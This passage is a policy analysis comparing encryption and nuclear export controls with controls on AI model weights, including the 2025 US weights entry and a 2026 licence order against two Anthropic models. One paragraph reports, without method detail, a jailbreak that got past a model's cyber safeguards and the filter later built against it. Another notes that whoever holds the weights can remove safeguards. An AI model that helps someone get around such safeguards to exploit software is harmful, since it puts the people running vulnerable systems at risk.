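Key length was an unusually convenient threshold because companies could state it exactly and mathematicians could calculate how much work each extra bit added to breaking the encryption. It still went out of date within a few years. A training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations would also go out of date. More ordinary commercial models will cross it as hardware gets cheaper, and better algorithms will let developers use less compute to train models as capable as those it was meant to cover. Raising the threshold would exempt the ordinary models, but also more of the capable ones.

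The intrusion-software dispute is also likely to recur. A model that finds software flaws can help people fix or exploit them, so a list entry based on this ability would cover defenders' tools. The 2017 exemptions would be hard to copy because they apply to information exchanged for a particular purpose, and someone who receives a weight file to protect one network can later use it to attack another. Conditions on the customer and the end-use would be easier to adapt, though they have the same weakness as catch-all controls.

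Treaty drafters should expect mistakes in the first version. The United States rewrote much of its encryption policy by itself in 1996 and 2000, but correcting the intrusion-software entry required the agreement of every Wassenaar member and took four years. A treaty that defined dangerous models badly would need a much faster amendment procedure, because several generations of models could appear in four years.

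The largest difference is that model weights are much harder to recreate than encryption software. A competent programmer could rebuild Snuffle from a short paper, but a paper describing a model would not let a reader reconstruct its weights. Printing a trillion 8-bit weights, at two characters per weight and 5,000 characters per page, would take 400 million pages. Training an equivalent model takes a great deal of computing power, data and skilled work. A control on closed weights could therefore delay a rival for longer than the encryption rules did, if nobody stole the file and no other developer published an equally good model.

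## How has the nuclear regime controlled designs and know-how?

Since the 1940s, governments have tried to keep nuclear weapon designs secret and to control fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that explodes in a bomb. Nuclear weapons are a closer parallel to AI models than encryption is, because making either a weapon or a model takes a scarce physical ingredient as well as knowledge. For a model, that ingredient is computing power. Controls on nuclear information include a US secrecy law, US licensing of help to foreigners, and guidelines agreed among exporting countries. International inspectors deal mainly with fissile material.

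### Secret from the moment of creation

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946. The first draft would have restricted technical information related to nuclear science but not the basic science itself. Quist recounts in *Security Classification of Information* that the line between the two proved hard to draw, so the final act controlled nearly everything. Restricting AI training recipes but not algorithmic insights would pose a similar problem.

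Since 1954 the US Atomic Energy Act has defined "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes only data that officials have removed from the category.

Most US government secrets become secret when an official classifies them. Restricted Data needs no such decision, so specialists call it "born classified". This applies no matter who creates it. A physicist with no clearance or government contract who works out a new bomb component has produced Restricted Data. The act lets her have the idea but forbids her to share it with anyone who lacks authorisation. Quist points out that she might also lose the right to keep her own notes.

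Under current federal regulations (eCFR), new information that fits the definition counts as classified until the Energy Department's classification director rules on it. If the information comes from private work, only the secretary or deputy secretary of energy can make the decision, and must do so in writing. According to Quist, the first such decision, in June 2001, concerned SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers.

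Officials have mostly used requests to control privately produced information. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the nuclear programme, asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s the commission asked four companies to stop private research on gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to separate its isotopes, and they complied. Such requests are easier to make when only a few firms do the work, whereas thousands of people in private companies and universities now work on AI training methods, and many of them publish.

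Congress loosened the policy in 1954 without changing the definition much. The 1946 act was based on the assumption that helping a country build reactors also helped it build bombs. The 1954 act allowed such help and relied on safeguards, meaning checks on nuclear material, to stop countries from diverting the material to weapons. Quist describes this as an implicit acceptance that some countries might divert it anyway.

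### Licences for blueprints and advice

In the United States, Part 810 of the Energy Department's regulations covers much of what a reactor engineer knows. When the department revised the rule in 2015, the National Law Review explained that it applies to unclassified, nonpublic technology for most of the fuel cycle, from converting uranium ore concentrate to reprocessing spent fuel. The rule also covers assistance, which it defines to include instruction, skills, training and working knowledge, according to the text on CustomsMobile.

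Part 810 applies to foreign persons inside the United States as well as abroad, so a company may need authorisation before a foreign engineer on its own staff can see certain drawings. This goes further than the minimum agreed by Wassenaar members, which doesn't cover briefings inside the exporting country. The Department of Energy has approved many transfers in advance. The eCFR's *Generally authorized activities* includes work in approved countries, provided it involves no sensitive nuclear technology. A company has to apply for a specific authorisation to transfer sensitive technology, such as enrichment.

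Forty-eight governments, including the United States, Russia and China, coordinate their export rules through the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Seven countries began meeting in 1975, after India's 1974 nuclear test showed that a state could misuse technology it received for peaceful purposes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes the group's documents as letters from the country that holds the chair. In one such letter, *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), the group explains that its guidelines are not legally binding and that each government makes its own licensing decisions.

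The main guidelines, in the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016), include a "trigger list" of items especially designed or prepared for nuclear use. Under the guidelines, technology directly associated with a listed item should face "as great a degree of scrutiny and control as will the item itself", as far as national law permits. The definition of technology closely resembles Wassenaar's and has the same exclusions for basic scientific research and anything in the public domain.

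The trigger list is so named because selling an item on it triggers a requirement for safeguards. Before a supplier sends centrifuge drawings to a country without nuclear weapons, that country should normally have accepted IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Inspectors then check the uranium that the buyer could enrich using the drawings, but not the drawings themselves.

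The guidelines also try to deal with copying. A buyer who passes on items made using transferred technology should obtain the same promises from the new recipient that the original supplier required. For dual-use items, the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019) extends the buyer's promise of peaceful use to "any replica thereof". A treaty on model weights could require similar promises about copies and derivative models, but a supplier would struggle to check whether the buyer had kept them.

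Suppliers are more cautious with enrichment. For established methods, they should avoid sharing the underlying design and manufacturing technology where practicable, and should seek terms that prevent the buyer from replicating the plant. The buyer can then produce enriched uranium without learning how to build the machines. Similarly, developers of closed-weight models let customers use a model without giving them its weights.

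### What IAEA inspectors check

States without nuclear weapons that join the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. They report how much they have and where they keep it. Inspectors audit the records, measure the material, and install seals and cameras. The agency uses 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as a rough guide to what one bomb needs.

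After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at sites where they had been checking its declared material. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose model text its board approved in May 1997. That text, *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1997), requires states to declare some research even if it involves no nuclear material.

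A state must give the location and a general description of any such fuel-cycle research that it funds, authorises, controls or commissions. It must also make "every reasonable effort" to report other research specifically related to enrichment, reprocessing or the processing of certain nuclear waste. It updates these declarations by 15 May each year and also provides its general plans for developing its fuel cycle over the next ten years.

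The definition of fuel-cycle research covers process and system development for steps such as enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing. It excludes theoretical and basic scientific research, and it does not list weapon design among the steps. If a national laboratory tests a new centrifuge rotor without uranium, the state must declare the location and describe the work in general terms. It probably doesn't have to declare theoretical research on the physics of rotating gases, or computer simulations of bomb designs, at the same laboratory.

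Under the protocol, the agency "shall not mechanistically or systematically seek to verify" states' declarations. But it can ask to visit a declared research site to resolve a question about whether what the state declared is true and whether it declared everything it should have. The agency normally gives at least 24 hours' notice. Inspectors can look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors, and examine relevant production and shipping records. The state can ask for arrangements that keep them from seeing commercially sensitive information or anything that could help others build weapons.

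States therefore declare activities, and the agency does not inventory knowledge. It has no register of everyone who can build a centrifuge or of every copy of the drawings. This limits what inspectors can promise, but it also makes their job possible, because they can look for traces of uranium on a wall or a machine but cannot see whether an engineer has memorised a design.

Countries with nuclear weapons declare even less. Under its version of the protocol, the UK reports fuel-cycle research only if it is done for or with a state without nuclear weapons, or is otherwise relevant to one. An AI agreement with similar exemptions would require the least reporting from the countries with the most advanced laboratories.

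The protocol's lists of activities and equipment have also gone out of date. The IAEA's board can amend them on the advice of an expert group, and changes take effect after four months. Yet *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (2022), from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, found that nobody had used this procedure in 25 years. The Nuclear Suppliers Group generally updates its lists every year, and a three-year review that ended in 2013 produced 54 amendments. An AI treaty would therefore need both a fast amendment procedure and someone with the job of using it.

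### Four cases of nuclear information getting out

In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began testing whether physicists could design a nuclear bomb from public information. Three people with new doctorates and no weapons experience worked on this Nth Country Experiment, named after the unknown next country to get the bomb. They chose an implosion design, which uses explosives to squeeze plutonium and is harder to get right than the gun-type bomb dropped on Hiroshima. When they needed experimental data, they described a test and laboratory staff told them what result it would give. The experiment ended in April 1967 after about three person-years of work, and the laboratory's weapons experts apparently judged the design credible.

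In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government argued that the article contained Restricted Data, and in March a federal judge in Wisconsin issued a preliminary injunction against publication. That September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter with much the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November. As with the encryption lawsuits, the dispute ended before a higher court could settle the constitutional question. Quist notes that the government has never taken any other private party to court for refusing to keep Restricted Data secret.

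The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan obtained enrichment technology through his work at a Dutch engineering firm that served Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company. He started there in 1972, helped translate documents on a German centrifuge in 1974, and left for Pakistan in December 1975 with centrifuge designs and information about suppliers. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeals court overturned the conviction in 1985 because he had not properly received the summons. Pakistan built centrifuges from these designs and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its weapons programme that December. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned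 him.

Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer, and his sons Urs and Marco had supplied Khan's network. Swiss investigators found digital nuclear weapon designs on the Tinners' computers. In November 2007 the Swiss government ordered the files destroyed so that nobody else could obtain them, and it announced the decision in May 2008. The designs had already passed through an international smuggling network, and nobody could rule out other copies. In 2009 the government announced that some copies had survived in the prosecutors' archives. A Swiss court convicted all three Tinners in 2012.

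The Tinner case most closely resembles the problem a treaty inspector would face with model weights. Switzerland had legal authority, physical possession of the computers and a strong reason to destroy the files, but it could account only for the copies it knew about, and it had overlooked some that it held itself. Inspectors searching a country for weight files it wanted to keep hidden would have a harder task.

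### Did fissile material do most of the work?

People often conclude from this history that secrecy slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but that the difficulty of obtaining fissile material did most to limit the number of nuclear-armed states. The Nth Country Experiment supports this view, since three beginners produced a credible design but could not have built it without plutonium. So does the Manhattan Project's spending, which totaled about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. More than four-fifths went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced the enriched uranium and plutonium, and only about 4% went to Los Alamos, which designed the bombs. Libya later obtained a weapon design through Khan's network but never had the fissile material to build the weapon.

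The obstacles of material and information overlap, however, because a state needs information to produce the material. Khan took designs for machines that produce fissile material, and these helped Pakistan far more than a bomb design alone would have. The best evidence that wartime secrecy worked also concerns production. In 1940 American physicists agreed to withhold a measurement showing that graphite would work well for slowing neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Quist suggests that the American result might have changed the German programme significantly. Germany also invested much less in its programme than the United States did, so the secrecy was probably only part of the reason it failed. Still, secrecy seems to have mattered more for producing the material than for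 making the bomb.

Tacit skill, which people learn on the job and can't fully write down, also slowed nuclear programmes. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons depend so heavily on such skill that states could partly "uninvent" them if a generation of designers retired without successors. The Nth Country Experiment doesn't refute this, because its physicists never had to cast plutonium or make explosives that detonated at exactly the right moment.

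Pakistan, Iran and Libya provide a better test, because they had related centrifuge designs and got very different results. Pakistan had Khan, a team of engineers and a large purchasing operation, and it was producing highly enriched uranium within about a decade. Iran bought its first designs from Khan's network in 1987 but did not enrich uranium in a full cascade of 164 centrifuges until 2006. Libya bought designs and many components from the network from 1997 onwards, but had not enriched a significant amount of uranium by the time it gave up its programme in 2003. Money, politics and foreign pressure also affected these programmes, and Libya stopped before all its orders had arrived. Even so, Libya's limited progress in six years suggests that drawings and parts were not enough.

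The usual conclusion is therefore right about weapon designs, but it understates how much know-how mattered. Fissile material was scarce partly because the machines that produce it were hard to build and run, even for people who had the plans.

### What would play the part of fissile material for AI?

Computing power plays this part reasonably well while a developer is training a model. Suppose a training run takes 10²⁶ operations and each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. The run needs

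10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 3,200 years of work for a single chip. A developer who wanted to finish in three months would need nearly 13,000 chips. Like an enrichment plant, an installation of that size is expensive and hard to hide, and running it takes skilled staff.

Running a trained model takes far less computing power than training it. A single server with eight chips, each with 192 gigabytes of memory, can hold a one-terabyte model with a trillion parameters. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Producing a billion tokens therefore takes about 2 × 10²¹ operations, or one fifty-thousandth of the training compute. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the figure further.

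Someone who steals the weights gets the benefit of the training compute without paying for it. Pakistan still had to build and operate an enrichment plant after Khan brought home the designs, whereas a thief with a finished model needs only a suitable server and software to run it. Running a large model efficiently takes some expertise, but much of the necessary software is public. The need for tacit skill would therefore protect a stolen model much less than it protected centrifuge technology, though it would still make the training recipe harder to reuse.

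The chips that run models are the nearest substitute for fissile material, since inspectors can count them. But chips can be reused to run different models, whereas a bomb uses up its plutonium. How well a limit on chips would work depends on how many copies of a model someone needs. At eight chips per copy, running 100,000 copies at once would take 800,000 chips. If each chip draws a kilowatt, that is 800 megawatts before cooling, about the output of a large power station. Controls on computing power could therefore do a lot to prevent harm that requires a huge number of copies, such as cyberattacks on thousands of organisations at once.

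They would do little about harm that needs only one server, such as finding a serious flaw in widely used software. Some plans would still need other physical inputs. For example, a person who used a model to design a pathogen would also need a laboratory and biological materials, which governments can control separately. An attack carried out entirely with software needs no such inputs, so the main protection would be keeping the weights secret. If that failed, governments could not rely on a scarce material to limit the damage.

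## What did the 2025 US control on closed model weights cover, and why was it withdrawn?

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department added the weights of the most advanced closed-weight models to its export control list. The entry was part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which also set worldwide licensing rules for advanced AI chips. Officials reasoned that a hostile country could get an advanced model either by training one, which takes thousands of chips, or by obtaining the weights of a finished one, so they controlled both chips and weights. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, the department announced it would not enforce the rule.

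### What entry 4E091 covered

The department gave the entry the code 4E091, where 4 stands for computers and E for technology. Brockmann found it unclear whether weights count as software or technology under the Wassenaar lists. The United States settled the question for its own list by creating a technology entry specifically for weights.

Entry 4E091 covered the "parameters" of models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, meaning any values the models learn during training. It did not cover the architecture, code, training data or training recipe. Officials noted that architectures and supporting code are often public, or easier to reverse engineer than new weights are to train. They regarded secret training methods as sensitive, and the rule's security standards for data centres required the same high protection for "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" as for weights.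 But a developer could have sent a description of those techniques abroad without a licence under 4E091.

The count of operations included the first long training run and all later training. A developer that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations for the main run and 2 × 10²⁵ for fine-tuning would have had a listed model, at 1.1 × 10²⁶. This prevented companies from staying under the threshold by splitting training into stages. The count left out the collection and curation of training data. It was less clear whether it included the computing power used when one model wrote training examples for another, which can be substantial. Distillation raised a similar problem, because a small model trained on a listed model's outputs might need far fewer than 10²⁶ operations of its own.

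### Published weights and a moving threshold

Two notes narrowed the entry considerably. Note 1 excluded models whose weights had been published, as well as private versions of those models if the extra training stayed within an allowance. Note 2 exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to train a model that matched the most advanced open-weight model on "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks".

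If C is the number of operations needed to match the best published model, the two notes amount to

threshold = 10²⁶ or C, whichever is higher

fine-tuning allowance = 2 × 10²⁵ or a quarter of C, whichever is higher.

Suppose the best published model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train and nobody could match it with fewer. The threshold stays at 10²⁶, and the allowance is a quarter of 9 × 10²⁵, or 2.25 × 10²⁵. A company that downloads the model and privately fine-tunes it with 2 × 10²⁵ operations has passed 10²⁶ in total, but it is within the allowance and needs no licence to export the result. If the company uses 3 × 10²⁵ instead, the new weights are listed. If another developer then publishes a model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match, the threshold rises to 3 × 10²⁶ and the company's weights are no longer listed.

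The reasoning behind Note 2 was sensible, since people have little reason to steal a closed model when they can download a better one. But the note also meant that a foreign company could remove American models from the US control list by publishing a stronger model. If the entry had been in force when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, for example, US officials would have had to work out how much computing power it would take to match that model.

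That estimate could have been difficult to make. Note 2 compared numbers of operations, although its purpose was to free closed models that were less capable than the best open one. For example, an efficient developer might publish the world's best model after using only 5 × 10²⁵ operations, while a less efficient company needs 1.5 × 10²⁶ for a weaker closed model. On a literal reading, the weaker model would stay on the list because it took more operations. Officials could have avoided this by basing C on the number of operations a typical developer would need, but the rule's preamble does not explain how they would calculate it.

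The notes also required a judgement about capability, which a compute threshold is supposed to avoid. The Department of Energy and the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested advanced models, were to determine which open-weight model was the most powerful. Exporters could then classify their own models using published guidance or a technical opinion from these two bodies, or ask the bureau for a decision. One government can give this job to its own agencies, but the parties to a treaty would have to agree on who chooses the benchmarks and who runs them.

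### The reasons for 10²⁶ and for sparing open weights

Officials called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance, citing research showing that performance depends heavily on parameter count, dataset size and compute. Compute is also practical because developers budget for it before training, so they know in advance whether a model will be listed. The bureau said it would consider better measures if they became available.

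According to the preamble, research links more compute to better performance "given a fixed model architecture", which is a narrower claim than the rule needed. Officials also credited secret algorithmic advances with allowing closed developers to get more from the same compute. Two models trained with 10²⁶ operations could therefore differ a good deal in what they can do, especially if they were trained a few years apart. At the rate of algorithmic progress cited in the RAND study, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in January 2025 would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ by January 2027, far below the threshold.

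Officials set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because they thought it was too late to control models trained with fewer. Companies already stored those models around the world, and foreign developers offered similar ones. The government's technical experts expected models trained with 10²⁶ operations to make it significantly easier to threaten national security, for example by building weapons of mass destruction or mounting cyberattacks. China's 2026 draft list reuses the figure.

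Probably no more than a handful of models met the threshold when the rule came out, and possibly none did, even counting any that companies had trained but not released. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not publish a count, but it described models trained with 10²⁶ operations as "the next generation" and knew of no open-weight model above that level. The number would have grown, since officials observed that leading developers were increasing the scale of their largest models severalfold each year. A developer that had reached 5 × 10²⁵ operations and tripled its scale annually would pass 10²⁶ in about eight months.

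The bureau excluded open-weight models from the control mainly because it judged that the best of them were less powerful than the best closed models and that, for the moment, their benefits outweighed their risks. Small research groups used open weights to study safety and defend against cyberattacks, and small companies had built many of the leading translation applications with them. Officials said they would keep watching the risks and might act later.

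A developer could therefore post its weights publicly without a licence, but might need one to send the same file privately to a single customer in Brazil. The 2000 encryption rules also treated published code more lightly than private exports, although they did require authors to notify the government. Exempting published weights makes more sense if companies have strong commercial reasons to keep their best weights private, because the list then covers the models a thief would most want, and few owners will publish just to escape it.

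### Who needed a licence

The rule required a licence to send listed weights to any country, including close allies. The treatment of an application depended on where the recipient, or its ultimate parent company, had its headquarters. Officials would presume approval for recipients headquartered in the United States or 18 partners: ten EU members (France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland), the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. They would presume denial for companies based anywhere else, so an applicant would need an unusually good case.

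The bureau justified this strictness by the damage a single leak could do, since it would be hard to stop further copies. Officials gave the example of a terrorist group obtaining an advanced model's weights, which would give it permanent access to all the model's abilities. Someone with the weights can also more easily remove the safeguards that developers build in against dangerous requests.

Many transfers within the favoured group would not have needed a licence application. The operative text, reproduced as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* in AGORA's online archive of AI policy documents, contains a licence exception for companies headquartered in the listed countries. They could receive weights at any site that met certain security conditions, except in Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. A US developer could have kept a copy of its model in its own secure data centre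 in India, but would have needed a licence to give that copy to an Indian company, which officials would probably have refused.

The security conditions required the data centre to meet the US government's standard for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, and an accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year. Server rooms could have no windows. The site needed either guards patrolling at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Staff with unescorted access had to pass vetting, which excluded people who had worked for the government, intelligence services or armed forces of an embargoed country.

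Other conditions dealt with copying. The weights had to sit on devices that held no other organisation's data, and the operator had to limit how fast information could leave through every connection to them. If someone could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface, such as one for sending questions and receiving answers. For the one-terabyte model described earlier, six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so the dividing line is

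8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 1.58 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 506,000 bits a second,

or roughly half a megabit per second, which is slower than most home internet connections. This condition was a practical response to the problem that a copy leaves the original in place, because an operator can watch how much data flows out even when nothing goes missing.

Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export to that person's home country. The bureau waived the licence requirement in such cases for permanent employees of companies based in the favoured group, so an Indian engineer at a Californian laboratory could work with listed weights without a licence. The nuclear rules in Part 810 are stricter about foreign staff. Similar rules would have greatly disrupted AI laboratories, which employ many foreign researchers, but the waiver made the control depend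 on the companies' own precautions against insiders.

### Weights trained abroad and in the cloud

The 2025 rule also applied to some weights that had never been in the United States. US export rules already covered certain foreign goods made with US technology, and the 2025 rule extended this approach to listed weights produced using advanced chips that were subject to those rules. Officials argued that nobody could train a model above the threshold without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers used chips made with US technology.

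A French company that trained a listed model in France on such chips would have needed a US licence to deliver the weights to a bank in Mumbai, with a presumption of denial. Compressing or fine-tuning the model on other chips first would not have changed this. On paper, the rule also applied to a Chinese developer sending closed weights from Beijing to a subsidiary in Malaysia, although it is hard to see how US officials would have detected or stopped the transfer.

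A cloud provider in Virginia might train a listed model for the American subsidiary of an Indian company and hand over the weights within the United States. The subsidiary could then email them to its parent in Mumbai. The bureau added this situation to its list of "red flags", or warning signs that an exporter should investigate. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model and, if so, either apply for a licence or tell the customer to apply. If the weights left illegally, the provider risked being treated as an accomplice. The rule placed no new restrictions on customers who used a finished model over the internet.

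### The withdrawal in May 2025

The bureau issued the framework as an interim final rule, so it could take effect before the public had commented. Comments were due on 15 May 2025, the day companies had to start complying. For the intrusion-software entry, the bureau had instead published a draft first and changed its plans after reading the objections.

On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the framework. *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, a note by the US law firm Akin, reports that Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler had told enforcement officials not to apply it. The department called the framework "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler replacement, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The department also said the rule had harmed diplomatic relations by giving dozens of countries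 "second-tier status", as quoted by the research company Kharon.

The chip designer Nvidia had also opposed the rule from the start, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) describes protests from US partners and allies about the rule's effects. A likely reason is that the rule's favoured group left out 17 of the EU's 27 members, including Poland, Austria and Portugal, along with Israel, India, Singapore and Switzerland. The rule also capped how many advanced chips most countries outside that group could import under ordinary licences.

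These complaints were mostly about chips, paperwork and the ranking of countries. The department did not single out the entry on model weights in any of the reasons it gave publicly. That is understandable, because in early 2025 the chip rules affected a large existing trade, whereas few companies owned weights above the threshold, and those that did had little wish to share them with outsiders.

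### When the entry left the regulations

The May announcement did not remove 4E091 from the law. In the web version of its press release, the department wrote that it had "announced" a rescission, but in the PDF it wrote that it had "initiated" one. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the matter. The department told the GAO in January 2026 that it had only begun the rescission process and that the framework remained in the Code of Federal Regulations.

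The process was slow. On 26 February 2026, the bureau sent a final rule to the White House for review. An earlier official notice had described the project as a plan to rescind parts of the framework. The regulatory blog post *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) reports that the bureau had withdrawn the rule by mid-March.

GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (May 2026) concluded that the framework was still legally in effect, and that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury warned that the government has five years to bring a case over an export violation, so a company that had relied on the press release still faced some legal risk if policy changed.

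The bureau removed the entry, 4E091, in a rule published on 19 November 2026 whose main purpose was to restrict remote access to advanced chips. Morrison Foerster confirm that the removal took effect immediately. The entry had been in the regulations for about 22 months. For the last 18 of them, companies were still legally required to comply with it, although the government had promised not to enforce it.

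### Evidence from a control that nobody enforced

The entry is good evidence that a government can define model weights for a control list. Its drafters stated what counted as a parameter and which training stages to include, and covered published models and private modifications in two short notes. A treaty drafter could reuse much of this. The notes also show that a simple numerical limit quickly becomes complicated. Before the entry had applied to any exports, the drafters had to add a moving threshold, an allowance for fine-tuning and a role for government testers.

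There is almost no evidence about how the entry would have worked. Officials expected the whole framework, including the chip rules, to produce about 800 additional submissions, but it was not enforced, so nobody could test this forecast. It is also unknown whether developers would have counted their operations honestly, auditors could have checked the count, or the security conditions would have stopped a determined thief. The claim over foreign-trained weights is the least tested part because it needed cooperation from companies and governments that had never agreed to it.

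The US, home to many of the leading AI developers, gave up on controlling weights within four months. This is weak evidence against listing them, because the weights entry was a small part of a large package that the government abandoned after a change of administration. The November 2026 rule is somewhat stronger evidence. The government had had 18 months to reconsider, and it kept some of the framework's chip provisions but deleted the weights entry, which suggests that it thought chips were the better thing to control.

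Even with full enforcement, 4E091 would have given officials only part of the information a treaty requires. A developer that kept its weights in the United States needed no licence, however many copies it made. If it moved them to its own secure data centre abroad under the licence exception, it had to keep records but did not have to report the transfer. The government could therefore have enforced 4E091 for years without a complete list of the models above the threshold.

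## Does using a model over the internet transfer a listed item?

Most people who use a closed-weight model never receive its weights. They send a question to the developer's servers, which run the model and send back only the answer. If a control list covers just the weight file, a foreign army could use a listed model every day without anyone transferring a listed item. Counting access as a transfer would bring that use under the list, along with every other question a foreigner asks the model. The US government treated access as a transfer in June 2026, when it told the AI company Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models.

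### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was released to the general public with strong safeguards against such uses. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive work.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes his demand for a licence before any export or transfer "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". A foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States.

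Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on a single company without a public rule or comment period. Officials had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The shutdown also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing them.

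The letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter gave no evidence for that risk. Officials had acted after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make the model work as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

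Anthropic disputed this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the claim is specific enough for others to check. The government gave much less detail. S&P Global (2026) reports that Under Secretary Kessler told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and that other departments had not reviewed it.

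On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in California that makes software for lawyers, sued in federal court in Washington to have the order set aside, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Its Canadian developers, who work from Canada, had lost a tool they relied on. Three days later, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and the permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's.

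The department lifted the order completely on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

### Does a user receive any technology?

A "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export even if nothing is sent abroad, as with the foreign staff covered by the 2025 weights rule. Lawyers call this a deemed export. A foreign engineer who opens a weight file has probably received technology in this sense.

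It is much less clear that someone who types a question into Fable 5 has received a listed item. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in a 2016 rule that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release. Theoretical or potential access is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the underlying technology.

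Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites older guidance that also favours the user. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS held that using software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both read the bill as a sign that the agency lacks this power now. That reading fits with what BIS told companies for years, but the bill alone proves little, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

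Harvard Law Review also draws an analogy with machine-readable object code. The deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code, even though a skilled person can reconstruct the source code from object code with enough effort. If sharing object code isn't a release despite the chance of reverse engineering, then letting someone use a model shouldn't be a release just because they might learn something about it from its answers. The argument is stronger for a hosted model, because the user doesn't hold a copy of anything. The analogy is weaker for users abroad, because the exclusion applies to people inside the United States, and a company that sends object code abroad is still exporting software.

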